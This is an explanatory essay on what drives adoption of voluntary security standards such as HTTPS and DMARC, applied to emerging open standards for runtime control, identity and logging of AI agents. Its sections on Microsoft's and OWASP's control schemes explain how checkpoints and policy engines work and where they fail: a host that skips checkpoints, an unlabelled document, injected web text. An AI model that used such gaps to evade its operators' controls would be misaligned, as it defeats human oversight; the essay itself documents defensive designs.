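# When voluntary security standards get adopted, and what that predicts for AI agent controls

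## What a voluntary security standard is and how its adoption is measured

A voluntary security standard is a published, vendor-neutral specification for a protection that no law requires anyone to use when the standard first appears. Much of the internet's security depends on such standards, but their adoption varies widely. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, put its share of the pages people open in Chrome at 95–99%. DMARC, which lets the owner of an email domain tell other mail systems how to treat messages that forge its name, is also widely used, but often without full enforcement. Berezin, in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, found a DMARC policy on 458,467 of the million most popular domains in July 2026, but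 only 46.9% of those policies asked receiving systems to quarantine or reject every message that failed the check.

In 2025 and 2026, companies and standards groups proposed a series of open specifications for controlling AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on someone's behalf. These specifications also depend on people choosing to adopt them, so it is again of practical interest why one earlier standard was widely adopted and the other only partly.

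### Who writes a standard and who has to act

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers, maintains many of the protocols that carry internet traffic and email, and publishes them in a numbered series called RFCs. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) does similar work for web pages and browsers. Industry consortia agree on specifications among their members. Single firms also write specifications, often for their own products, and later donate them.

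A protocol's official status is a poor guide to how widely it is used. Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, a set of case studies published as RFC 5218, found that many successful protocols began outside the standards bodies, which stepped in only afterwards. HTTP, the protocol underneath the web, became popular before the IETF refined it. SSH, which administrators use to log in to distant machines, had no open specification at first. DMARC had only informational status at the IETF until May 2026, when it reached the formal standards track. By then, hundreds of thousands of domains were already publishing DMARC policies.

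For a standard to spread, implementers have to build it into products, operators have to switch it on, and users (people or other programs) have to rely on it. With HTTPS, the makers of browsers and server software built it into their products. Website operators then had to obtain a certificate, a digital document used to verify a site's identity, while visitors had to do almost nothing.

Sometimes one operator adopts a standard on behalf of many others. For *Top 1 Million Analysis*, Helme (2026) crawled the most popular websites in June 2026 and found that 289,021 of the 819,002 sites that answered had Report-To, a setting that tells browsers where to send error reports. About 97% of those sites pointed to the same address at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for other people's websites and turns on this kind of error reporting by default. Nearly all of the measured adoption therefore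 reflects a single decision by Cloudflare.

### Publication, deployment, enforcement

People use "adoption" to mean three things. Publication means declaring support, deployment means running the mechanism, and enforcement means refusing whatever fails the check. A bank publishes when it adds a DMARC record to the domain name system, the public directory that mail servers consult. A mailbox provider deploys when its servers look up that record and test incoming mail against it. The provider enforces when it rejects a message for failing that test.

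DMARC builds on two older standards. SPF lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail, and DKIM attaches a digital signature to each message. A message passes DMARC if it passes at least one of these checks for a domain that belongs to the same organisation as the address in the "From" line. The owner states in the domain's DMARC record one of three preferences for messages that fail: do nothing, quarantine, or reject.

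Email specialists use "enforcement" in a slightly different sense. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current text of the standard, defines it as a state of the domain's own record in which the owner has chosen something stronger than "do nothing" for the domain and all its subdomains. The receiving system does not have to honour that preference. Enforcement rates based on DMARC records therefore count requests to refuse forged messages. They do not measure how many forged messages receivers actually refuse, which nobody can look up in a public directory.

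A domain owner can use a "do nothing" policy for monitoring. In the mode Herr and Levine describe, the owner collects reports on who is sending mail in its name and repairs its own systems before asking anyone to block anything. But many owners do not collect the reports. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, scanned 100,000 popular domains daily from April 2025. At the start, 15.5% of the valid records neither protected recipients nor gave an address for reports. Any survey that counts published records would still count these as adoption.

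On the web, the enforcing party is the browser. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, announced in October that Chrome now asks all users for permission by default before it makes an insecure connection. Users can click through the warning, so this is a mild form of refusal. Browsers can also use warnings to enforce the details of a standard. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), from 15 March 2027 Chrome will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on an issuing authority with one particular type of cryptographic key, ECDSA P-256. Operators of the affected sites will have to replace their certificates even though they have already published and deployed HTTPS.

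Websites, like email domains, can adopt a security standard without getting much of its protection. A Content Security Policy lists the sources from which a web page may load scripts and other material, mainly to stop attackers from inserting their own code. Helme found one on 170,057 sites, up from 1,365 in 2015. Of these policies, 46.8% contained "unsafe-inline", an instruction that usually removes much of the protection.

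### The choice of denominator

An adoption figure is a fraction, and the choice of denominator can shift it more than years of real change. Felt, Barnes and colleagues illustrated this in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (2017). Suppose two people each run a search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and then visit the same nine results in the same order, none of which uses it. Alice opens every result in a new tab, so she loads Google once and 10% of her page loads use HTTPS. Bob uses a single window and presses "Back" between results, reloading Google each time, so 50% of his do.

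Counting individual requests also distorts measures of HTTPS adoption, because a single page can trigger hundreds of them. If someone splits an hour equally between an HTTPS page that makes nine requests and an HTTP page that makes one, their browsing will count as 90% secure.

Counting websites avoids both problems, but the result depends on which websites are counted. In February 2017, Felt and colleagues found HTTPS available on 87% of the world's top 100 sites, 40% of the top million, and 10% of the machines that answered a scan of the internet's older (IPv4) addresses. When they counted only sites that sent visitors to HTTPS by default, the share fell to 23% of the top 100 and 10% of the top million. They concluded that no single measure captures adoption, and advised using page loads to measure the effect on users and the longer list of sites to measure the effect on developers. The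 two measures can differ sharply because people do most of their browsing on relatively few sites. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Savage and Voelker, 2018) attributed the protection of most page visits to a minority of popular sites.

Recent counts differ just as widely in what they cover. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of a recurring web survey, counts both home pages and the requests they trigger. For *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, Chenard looked up the records of popular domains on a single day in August 2026. DMARCguard, an email-security vendor, has collected figures from other companies, including Cloudflare's for messages in transit and the security firm Red Sift's for 73.3 million domains.

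| Standard | Denominator and test | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Pages opened in Chrome | 95–99% | Thompson and colleagues |
| HTTPS | Requests made by mobile pages | 98.8% | HTTP Archive |
| HTTPS | Mobile home pages | 97.3% | HTTP Archive |
| HTTPS | Top-million sites that answered: redirect to HTTPS | 80% | Helme |
| DMARC | Messages in transit: pass the check | 89% | DMARCguard, from Cloudflare |
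| DMARC | Top 100,000 domains: have a policy | 58.1% | Chenard |
| DMARC | Top-million sites that answered: have a policy | 49% | Helme |
| DMARC | 73.3 million domains: have a policy | 14.9% | DMARCguard, from Red Sift |

These figures are consistent with one another. A site that offers HTTPS but leaves its insecure address working fails Helme's test but probably passes the HTTP Archive's, because browsers now try HTTPS first. The 89% for email counts messages rather than adopters, so a few large senders with correct records can account for much of it. The 14.9% figure must cover many domains that never send mail, though forgers can still use their names.

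Even a small change in which connections are counted can affect measured adoption. When Thompson and colleagues left out private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, the HTTPS share for Chrome on Linux rose from 84% to nearly 97%. They also point out that an attacker needs only one insecure connection, so a share close to 100% can overstate security.

The numerator also depends on what counts as adoption. Among the domains in his sample that publish DMARC, Chenard found that 64.0% had a policy of quarantine or rejection, compared with Berezin's 46.9% for the top million. The figures differ partly because more popular domains tend to be better run, and partly because Berezin leaves out policies that apply to only a fraction of messages. The definition changes the result even within a single dataset. In Länge and colleagues' data, 16.1% of domains have an "effective" configuration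 if a policy of rejection is enough. The figure drops to 14.4% if the owner must also receive reports, and to 13.1% if the policy must cover subdomains and every message as well.

### Success, failure and the time it takes to tell

Thaler and Aboba call a protocol successful when it meets its original goals and is widely deployed. A protocol can be widely deployed without being used between organisations. One of their examples of success is DHCP, which assigns network addresses within a home or an office. Some agent controls may likewise be used heavily inside companies, where outside surveys can't detect them.

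They give three signs of failure: no mainstream implementations exist, products exist but nobody installs them or turns the feature on, or the feature is on but nothing uses it. They treat all three as symptoms and look for the cause in what each party stands to gain or lose.

DMARC fits this scheme poorly. It shows none of the three signs, since software supports it, domains publish it and mail systems run the check every day. Yet one of its stated goals is to reduce the number of forged messages that get delivered, and a record that requests no action on messages that fail the check contributes little to that. This shortfall is covered by the first half of the definition, meeting the original goals, but not by the three signs. A forecast based only on whether a standard had come into use would also miss it.

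Every protocol shows all three signs of failure on the day it appears, so Thaler and Aboba warn against judging one too early and suggest allowing about 5 to 10 years for an average protocol. HTTPS arguably needed longer. In 2015, some two decades after Netscape introduced it, it accounted for only about 30–45% of the pages people opened in Chrome. On the 5-to-10-year estimate, it would be fair to judge the agent standards of 2025 and 2026 somewhere between 2030 and 2036. Low uptake now only weakly suggests that they will fail. A long list of supporting companies is not much evidence of success either, because it counts only as publication. Any forecast made today has to rely on what caused earlier standards to spread or stall.

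### AI agents and the competing explanations

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions through software tools on someone's behalf. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment service. It selects a tool, and the surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished. A mistake can therefore cause a wrong payment or a deleted file, as well as incorrect text.

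An agent-control standard is an open specification for identifying, authorising, constraining, stopping or logging AI agents, so that everyone who deals with an agent can use the same method. The company operating the agent has reason to want to inspect each action before it happens and to have a record afterwards. The person the agent works for wants it to stay within the permission they gave and to stop when told. A shop or bank that deals with the agent cannot see inside it, so it needs a way to establish whose agent it is and what it may do. Each of them could build its own controls, but a company may run agents from several suppliers with tools from dozens more, and a bank can hardly handle a different form of identification for every agent maker.

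There are four competing explanations for why some voluntary standards spread and others don't. The simplest is that people adopt a protection when it benefits them, whatever others do. Another is pressure from gatekeepers, such as browser makers and mailbox providers, whose products stand between others and their users, and who can put holdouts at a disadvantage. Law and procurement may matter more than either, if governments require a protection or refuse to buy products without it. Or timing may matter most, because a design that arrives early gets built into the systems around it and stays in use even after a better one appears.

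## The open standards proposed for controlling AI agents

The first open standards for AI agents were mostly for connecting them to other systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and most large AI companies now support, gives agents a common way to reach tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. Proposals for controlling what connected agents do came later, and by December 2026 they covered five functions: checking actions as they happen (runtime control), establishing whose agent it is and what it may do (identity and delegation), signing agents in at businesses, letting agents and services find each other's capabilities and rules (discovery), and logging.

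Two separate projects for runtime control are easy to confuse because they have almost the same name and the same abbreviation, ACS. The Agent Control Standard, begun at the security company Zenity, was made public on 27 May 2026. Microsoft published its Agent Control Specification on 2 June.

### Runtime hooks

Both projects rely on the runtime hook, a defined point in an agent's operation where outside software can inspect an action before it happens. At the hook, the host (the software around the model) pauses and sends that outside software the details of the planned action, such as the tool, the arguments, the identity in use and the earlier turns of the conversation. It then waits for an answer. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) describes the mechanism in roughly this way on behalf of Pillar Security, a vendor that helped found the Agent Control Standard.

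Most agent frameworks already have hooks, but each has its own kind, so a company that uses four frameworks has to write the same rule four times. The available hooks also keep changing. Geordie (2026), another security vendor, compiled a guide to the control points on five kinds of agent platform, including those from Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and warned readers that a hook missing in August might exist by the time they read the guide.

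When Microsoft announced its specification, it described the weaknesses of other ways to restrain an agent. A system prompt can include an instruction to keep confidential material inside the company, but that instruction sits in the same stream of text as the user's requests and anything an attacker has planted in a web page. Classifiers that look for dangerous content often receive only an isolated piece of text, with no information about which tool is about to run. General-purpose policy engines return definite decisions about permissions, but someone still has to work out when in the agent's loop to call them and how to act on the result. Microsoft has a product to promote, but its criticisms are fair, and the Agent Control Standard's founders make much the same case.

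### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard has three layers, called Instrument, Trace and Inspect. Only Instrument can stop an agent. At set points called hooks, the host sends a message to a "Guardian Agent", a separate program that holds the company's rules, and the Guardian returns a verdict. Version 0.1.0 of the standard lists 16 hooks, which cover the start and end of each session and turn, messages to and from the user, tool calls and their results, retrieval of stored knowledge, memory reads and writes, the condensing of long conversations, and the start and stop of any sub-agent.

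The Guardian has five possible verdicts: allow, deny, modify, ask and defer. (The Agent Control Standard's launch announcement lists only the first three.) "Ask" and "defer" are for actions that the Guardian does not decide on immediately. "Modify" lets an action go ahead in a different form. OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, an earlier specification with the same design, has an example in which an agent tries to fetch every field of every record in a customer database. The Guardian rewrites the query to return only the names and identification numbers of the first 100 customers.

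The mandatory core also includes features meant to make the exchange hard to tamper with. The host and the Guardian first establish which capabilities each supports. The session record carries a running cryptographic hash, so a later change to an earlier entry would be detectable. The host can attach a statement of what the agent is meant to do, which nobody may alter once it is set.

Trace covers records of what the agent did. It adds agent-specific fields to OpenTelemetry, a common format for data about running software, and to OCSF, a common format for security events, so the records can go into a company's existing monitoring systems. Inspect produces an "agent bill of materials", an inventory of the agent's models, tools, memory stores and sources of knowledge. It extends three existing formats for listing software components (CycloneDX, SPDX and SWID). Unlike an ordinary software inventory,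 this one has to update itself while the agent runs. In one of OWASP's examples, a user asks about a PDF, the agent finds a new tool for reading PDFs, and the tool appears in the inventory. The security team's software can then disable the tool if nobody has approved it.

Fogel describes the Agent Control Standard as a small mandatory core with optional profiles for observability, the live inventory, data lineage tracking and quantum-resistant signatures. This makes it easier to start adopting the standard, but it will also make adoption figures harder to interpret. Two products could both truthfully claim to support the standard when only one keeps an inventory or emits usable logs.

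The Agent Control Standard is at an early stage. The roadmap in a copy of its README begins with definitions and documentation, followed by an instrumented agent and a sample Guardian, and then the inventory formats. The 0.1.0 text already defines the "deny" and "modify" verdicts, but a working agent that supports them comes in the last stage, together with changes to MCP and A2A so that they can carry those verdicts.

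There is little evidence that the Agent Control Standard is in use. Fogel writes that Pillar is adopting it across its platform, which is a vendor's statement of intent. Joch's *AOS Conformance* describes the Joch project as a faithful implementation of OWASP's earlier standard. Neither source gives a number of agents or blocked actions. Of the three levels of adoption, nearly everything public about the Agent Control Standard shows only publication.

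### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* separates deciding from enforcing. The host collects the facts, the engine applies the policy to them and returns a verdict, and the host must then carry it out. The specification describes the engine as stateless, deterministic and "fail-closed". A stateless engine remembers nothing between calls, so the host has to send a complete snapshot each time. A deterministic engine always gives the same verdict for the same policy and inputs, and an error inside a fail-closed engine results in a refusal.

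There are eight checkpoints, which Microsoft calls intervention points:

- before the agent starts and before it shuts down
- when input arrives and before the final output leaves
- before and after each call to the model
- before and after each tool call

The engine can return "allow", "warn" (go ahead, but record a warning), "deny", "escalate" or "transform". Under "escalate", the host sends the action to an approver and must block it if none is available. Under "transform", the host substitutes an altered version, such as a message with the sensitive parts removed.

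The company's rules go into a portable policy file, or manifest. The file specifies which policy applies at which checkpoint, describes the tools and their clearances, and can list annotators, such as a classifier that scores text before the policy runs. The rules can be written in Rego or Cedar, two policy languages that many security teams already know. In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not write to anyone outside the company, and a single file ties that rule to the checkpoint before a tool call. Python and Node.js agents that load this file get the same refusal. A company that changes its agent framework can, in principle, keep its policy.

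Because of this separation, the engine cannot stop anything by itself. A host that skips a checkpoint or ignores a "deny" defeats the control, and the policy file will look the same as before. Microsoft tests whether its four software kits return identical verdicts, but those tests do not cover whether a particular company's host enforces them.

Microsoft released the code under the permissive MIT licence. It is in public preview, so details may still change, and the sample file in the announcement has the version number 0.3.1-beta. The documentation lists eleven endorsements under the heading "Trusted by partners", but few are evidence of use. Aviatrix and KPMG refer to experience in a private preview, and IBM says it has built agents for clients through its experience with the specification. Other companies describe how their own monitoring products fit alongside it. Zscaler writes about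 its own products without mentioning the specification, and Bigspin praises something called AgentShield. None of the endorsements includes figures for how many agents run under the policies or how often the engine has refused an action. They are still somewhat better evidence than the Agent Control Standard has, because at least two named companies outside Microsoft report having run the software.

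### A confidential document and a shared channel

A case mentioned in Microsoft's announcement shows what a runtime check adds. Suppose an employee asks an agent to read next year's pricing plan and post the main points to a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. The plan is labeled "confidential," and two customers belong to the channel.

An ordinary access check determines whether a given credential may reach a given resource. Here, the document store checks whether the agent may open the plan using the employee's permissions, and it may. Slack then checks whether the agent's token allows it to post in the channel, and it does, because the agent posts meeting summaries there every week. Both checks give the correct result, but the two permitted actions together leak the plan. Neither system can detect the leak, because the document store has no record of where the text goes next and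 Slack has no record of where it came from.

With the Agent Control Specification in place, the same request could go like this:

1. The agent opens the plan. At the checkpoint after the tool call, before the text reaches the model, the host notes the "confidential" label and keeps it with the session's history.
2. The model writes a summary and selects the Slack tool. The host pauses at the checkpoint before the tool call.
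3. The host puts together a snapshot containing the message, the name of the channel, the earlier tool calls and the label. An annotator looks up the channel's members and adds that two of them are outsiders.
4. The engine applies a rule that material from a confidential session may not go to anyone outside the company, and returns "deny".
5. The host does not call Slack, and the refusal goes into the log.

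The company could also have written the rule to return "escalate", so that a manager decides, or "transform", so that a redacted summary goes out. Under the Agent Control Standard, the host would send the planned Slack call to the Guardian Agent, which would apply a similar rule and could return "deny", "modify" or "ask".

The policy layer therefore now keeps a record of what the agent has accessed and lets rules use it. But the protection depends on the facts the host supplies. If nobody labelled the pricing plan, the rule won't block the agent from posting it. Failing closed does not solve this, because it covers errors in the engine and a missing label may not cause one. A crude rule also blocks harmless messages. Once the agent has opened the plan, it can't post even a lunch invitation to that channel unless the text of the message is checked separately. Companies that find this irritating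 will be tempted to downgrade "deny" to "warn", much as many domain owners have left their DMARC policies at "do nothing".

### Overlap between the two runtime standards

| | Agent Control Standard | Agent Control Specification |
|---|---|---|
| First public | 27 May 2026 | 2 June 2026 |
| Home | OWASP GenAI Security Project | Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit |
| Licence | MIT | MIT |
| Checkpoints | 16 | 8 |
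| Verdicts | allow, deny, modify, ask, defer | allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform |
| Source of the verdict | A separate Guardian Agent | A policy engine that the host loads |
| Main thing standardised | Messages between host and Guardian | The policy file and how the engine evaluates it |

The Agent Control Standard and Microsoft's scheme overlap heavily. Both put checks around user input, tool calls and output, and both can alter an action as well as refuse it. "Modify" is roughly equivalent to "transform", and "ask" is close to "escalate". The Agent Control Standard covers more of the agent's internal workings, with separate hooks for memory and sub-agents. Under Microsoft's scheme, a company that wanted to check what an agent writes to its memory would probably have to treat the write as a tool call.

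The Agent Control Standard and Microsoft's specification also standardise different parts of the problem, so they could work together. A Guardian Agent that receives messages in the Agent Control Standard's format could use Microsoft's engine and a Microsoft policy file to reach its verdict. However, the two had not converged by December 2026. Microsoft's announcement and documentation do not mention the Agent Control Standard, and OWASP's announcement about the standard does not mention Microsoft's project. If anything, Microsoft has tied its specification more closely to its own toolkit. According to the documentation, the code now belongs to the toolkit, and the "transform" verdict is a change the toolkit's version made to the original design.

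A company that builds agent platforms takes a risk by supporting either standard, because both are early versions. If it supports both, it has to maintain two sets of hooks for nearly the same purpose.

### Identity, sign-in, discovery and logging

A runtime check covers only agents that a company runs itself, so a bank or shop needs another way to identify somebody else's agent. Much of the work on this problem builds on OAuth, an IETF protocol that lets a person give software limited access without sharing a password, as when an app asks to see your calendar. Token exchange, a 2020 extension, allows the access token to name both the person and the software acting for them, so the bank can tell a customer from the customer's agent. Anyone may implement these protocols free of charge. OAuth is used almost everywhere, but the extensions for agents are much less settled.

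Individuals are also proposing standards to fill the gaps. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, but a draft expires after six months and carries no endorsement. One such draft, *AOCL*, appeared in August 2026, after both runtime standards had come out. It starts from the observation that no widely adopted standard covers the whole path of an agent's action, from verifying the agent's identity through checking policy and delegating the work to recording the result.

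Sign-in is further along where an employer controls both the agent and the application it connects to. Okta, which sells sign-in systems to companies, introduced a method called Cross App Access in 2025, and the IETF's OAuth working group has taken up the underlying protocol. When an employee's agent needs data from another of the company's applications, it first goes to the company's central sign-in service. The service applies the employer's rules and issues a signed statement, which the agent exchanges for access to the application. The employer can then see and withdraw the connection in one place, instead of relying on each employee to approve it separately. An outside agent acting for a customer has no such central service to issue a statement for it. The Personal Agent Protocol and cryptographic identification for bots are attempts to handle these outside agents.

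Discovery means publishing information at a predictable address so that software can find it without prior arrangement. In A2A, an agent publishes a "card" listing its skills and the kind of sign-in it requires. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took over A2A from Google in June 2025, and A2A has a permissive licence (Apache 2.0). A card describes what an agent can do, which is of limited help in controlling it. An Internet-Draft by Schrock, so far the work of one person, comes closer to control. A service would publish a list of its "consequential actions", those that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as payments, deletions and changes of permission. For each action, it would state what authorisation and evidence it requires from any agent, and the check would have to happen before the action takes effect.

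Logging has the strongest foundations, because OpenTelemetry and OCSF were established open-source formats before anyone applied them to agents. But two companies could log in the same format and keep very different records. A sample security event in OWASP's Agent Observability Standard includes the agent's step-by-step reasoning, the tools it used and the customer data it reached. Microsoft's engine records the decision, the reason code, the policy and the time taken, but by default leaves out prompts, tool arguments and model output. This keeps secrets and personal data out of the logs, but an investigator looking into the pricing plan who learned that a rule had blocked the message would have to look elsewhere for its contents.

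### Who writes and owns the standards

The standards bodies roughly divide the work, though nobody assigned it. The IETF handles protocols that have to work between organisations, chiefly OAuth. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the sign-in standard built on OAuth, works on how identity systems should represent agents. W3C community groups discuss how agents should communicate and how a web page might offer its functions to an agent in the browser, although their reports are not W3C standards. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that includes most of the large AI companies, mainly produces guidance, including a catalogue of nearly 40 threats to MCP. Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) specifies what a runtime control product should do: intercept an action, evaluate it in the context of the session so far, decide how to handle it, and keep a record that shows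 any tampering. AARM overlaps with both runtime standards, but it sets requirements for a system, while they define interfaces. NIST, the US government's standards agency, has its own initiative.

The Agentic AI Foundation, the best-known foundation in the field, owns no control standard. The Linux Foundation set it up in December 2025 to give several popular projects a neutral home. Anthropic contributed MCP, OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md (a simple file of instructions for coding agents) and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the other founding members. The foundation still matters for control because the Agent Control Standard's roadmap depends on changes to MCP and A2A. The standard's contributors can propose that MCP carry a "deny" verdict, but MCP's maintainers would have to accept the change.

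The Agent Control Standard's launch announcement promised that no single company would own or control the specification, but both of the coordinators it named worked at Zenity: Michael Bargury, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, and Rock Lambros, the director of AI standards and governance. In September the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received the standard as a donation. This was a step towards neutral governance, since OWASP is a non-profit, best known for its lists of common software flaws. The Agent Observability Standard on OWASP's site appears to be the standard's predecessor, because the two share a three-part structure, several hook names and some nearly identical sentences. Zenity's people were also already prominent at OWASP, where Bargury co-leads the work on scoring AI vulnerabilities, according to Zenity.

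The same September announcement welcomed F5, a company that manages and secures network traffic, as a new Gold Sponsor. On 3 December, F5 agreed to buy Zenity for about $700 million, using cash and a loan of up to $500 million, according to InsiderPost's *F5 to acquire Zenity for $700 million* (2026). F5 expects to complete the purchase in the second quarter of its 2027 financial year if regulators approve. F5 would then employ the standard's original coordinators while sponsoring the project that hosts the standard. There is no sign that F5 bought influence over the standard, and the MIT licence would let unhappy contributors copy it and continue without either company. For most open specifications, however, the people paid to work on them set the direction.

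F5 has commercial reasons both to want more hooks and to not want them. According to *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026), the reasoning behind the deal is that Zenity understands what an agent is meant to do but can enforce rules only as far as each platform's integrations allow, while F5 can block traffic on the network but lacks that context. More hooks on more platforms would make Zenity's products work better. But F5 also sells a way to enforce rules on agents whose platforms lack good hooks, and that business would suffer if every platform had them.

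Microsoft wrote the Agent Control Specification, keeps it in its own toolkit and also sells platforms for building agents. The licence is open and Microsoft invites contributions, but no outside body governs the project.

In December 2026 Microsoft also joined OpenAI, Nvidia and the software company Notion in committing to support common formats, so that customers can move their documents, instructions and agent skills from one AI product to another. The group's public letter, Interoperable Context (2026), is dated 7 December, and PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Team Up to Make AI Data Portable* (2026) reported the effort the same day. The companies invite others to join a working group, but the letter contains no new specification and creates no governing body. Anthropic and Google are not among the four companies, although the letter names MCP as one of the foundations to build on. It also accepts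 that platforms may keep conversation histories and memories private. The letter does not address agent controls such as access policies, approvals or the power to stop an agent, so a customer who moved to a new agent could transfer what the old one had learned about their work without transferring the rules that had restrained it.

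## The view that standards spread when each adopter gains

The simplest explanation of adoption is that a standard spreads when the people who do the work also get the benefit, beginning with the very first of them. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, turned this idea into an economic model. Thaler and Aboba reached a similar view from case studies, and they list seven factors that help a protocol get started:

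- positive net value, ideally for every organisation that has to change something
- incremental deployability, meaning that early adopters gain something while the rest of the internet still lacks the protocol
- freely available code
- freedom from legal and financial restrictions on use
- a specification that anyone can obtain
- an open process for maintaining it
- good technical design

The first two factors mattered most in their cases. Openness became important when rival protocols offered comparable benefits. Many people credit open code for the victory of IPv4, the internet's basic addressing protocol, over Novell's IPX, which arguably had the better design. Technical quality had little effect on whether a protocol got started. Security also had little effect, because attackers often take an interest only once a protocol is popular. Most of the agent standards already have public specifications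 and permissive licences, so openness can't do much to separate the likely successes from the likely failures, which leaves the first two factors.

RFC 8170, *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), applies the same reasoning to moving from an old protocol to a new one. The benefits should exceed the costs for each organisation involved, and the costs include retraining staff and changing billing systems as well as buying equipment. Often an organisation benefits only after many others have moved, so everyone has an incentive to wait. A "flag day", on which everybody switches at once, is impractical on a network as large as the internet, so the old and new protocols run side by side. Organisations then have to maintain both, and attackers can pick the weaker one. Thaler wants every transition plan to explain what each party stands to gain, and warns that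 wishful thinking can distort the answer.

### A model of the first adopter's problem

Ozment and Schechter consider a network of users who each decide whether to adopt a security technology. Let A be the set of users who have adopted it, b_i(A) the benefit to user i of being among them, and c_i the cost to user i. User i adopts when

b_i(A) > c_i

An adopter's benefit from a standard never falls when somebody else adopts it, and it usually rises. This network effect creates the bootstrapping problem. If the first few adopters would end up worse off, nobody goes first, even when universal adoption would make everyone better off.

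To draw a curve, they treat all users as alike and let the benefit depend only on x, the fraction who have adopted. They adapt a formula from Odlyzko and Tilly in which each user's benefit rises quickly at first and then more slowly:

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

Here M is the benefit to each user once everyone has adopted. The paper plots its curves without giving numbers, so the values below are only illustrative. With M = 5, Q is about 147.4. If adoption costs each user c = 2, the benefit, ln(1 + 147.4x), exceeds the cost once x passes (e² − 1)/147.4, or about 4.3%. Every adopter loses until adoption reaches that tipping point, after which the standard spreads without help.

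The low figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Under an older assumption, Metcalfe's law, a user's benefit grows in proportion to the number of other users, so B(x) is roughly 5x. With the same cost and final benefit, the tipping point is 40%. Anyone who expects a standard to keep spreading once a few percent of users have adopted it is assuming that the earliest adopters benefit a great deal from one another's adoption.

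### The extra cost of authentication

Standards for verifying who sent a message have a further difficulty. Suppose Bob's software can check signatures, and an unsigned message arrives in Alice's name. The message is a forgery if Alice signs everything she sends, but it may be genuine if she has never adopted signing, and Bob doesn't know which is the case. If he accepts unsigned messages, he loses most of the protection, but if he rejects them all, he cuts himself off from everyone who hasn't adopted the standard.

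The cost of cutting off non-adopters shrinks as more people adopt. Suppose it is 4(1 − x), where the 4 is again illustrative. The total cost becomes 2 + 4(1 − x), and the tipping point rises from about 4% to about 45%. If the basic cost c then falls from 2 to 0.5, the tipping point drops to about 23%.

| Share who have adopted | Benefit | Cost without cut-off, c = 2 | Cost with cut-off, c = 2 | Cost with cut-off, c = 0.5 |
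|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 2 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| 10% | 2.76 | 2 | 5.60 | 4.10 |
| 25% | 3.63 | 2 | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| 50% | 4.31 | 2 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| 100% | 5.00 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

In this example, cheaper software helps much less than avoiding the cut-off would. One way to avoid it is to give Bob a trustworthy record of who has promised to sign. He can then reject unsigned messages from senders on the record and still accept them from everyone else. DMARC does something like this for email. A domain's policy serves as the record, and domains without a policy can still send mail.

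### Six remedies

Two of the six ways Ozment and Schechter describe to overcome the bootstrapping problem are mandates. A global mandate fines everyone who refuses, so even the first user gains by adopting. They considered this impossible for the internet because no government has authority over all of it. A partial mandate compels only enough users to reach the tipping point. In the worked example, that means compelling 4% of users for an ordinary protection and 45% for authentication, which would be very different political tasks.

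The paper's own example of a partial mandate is discouraging. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, and it spread among merchants and banks, but the merchants' adoption gave other websites little reason to follow. In 2006 there were still fewer than 300,000 certificates in use, while .com alone had 40 million registered names.

Bundling attaches the standard to something immediately useful. Subnetwork adoption relies on a group large enough to benefit by itself, as when companies bought fax machines to connect their own offices. Coordination gets separate organisations to adopt at the same time, although somebody has to recruit them and hold them to the agreement. Thaler gives the example of World IPv6 Launch, when the Internet Society persuaded competing companies to turn on the newer addressing protocol in the same period, so none had to fear losing customers to a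 rival that waited. The last remedy, a subsidy, lowers the cost of adopting. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for open-source DNSSEC software, and free certificates later made HTTPS less expensive to adopt.

The model can count avoiding a fine or a browser warning as a benefit of adopting, so it can explain the spread of any standard, including cases that rival views attribute to outside pressure. To be testable, the view must be limited to the claim that, without such pressure, a standard spreads if the first adopter gains from it and stalls otherwise. Two pairs of standards provide a rough test.

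### SSH and DNSSEC

Before SSH, administrators logged in to distant machines with programs such as telnet, which sent passwords over the network unencrypted, and they already feared that someone would intercept those passwords. SSH encrypted the connection and kept nearly the same commands, so switching took little effort. Most people used it to reach machines in their own organisation, and the administrators who wanted the protection could require everyone there to use it. An organisation that switched got almost the full benefit at once, whatever other organisations did.

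SSH also had an easy way around Bob's problem. The first time a user connects to a machine, the program accepts the machine's key on trust and remembers it. If the key later changes, the program can warn the user. Thaler and Aboba report that experts criticised this "leap of faith" but users liked it. The alternatives needed a central key server or a system of certificates, and sometimes required work from people who would gain nothing. SSH had already caught on by the time a later version addressed the first version's technical problems, which included a flaw that let an attacker sit between the two machines.

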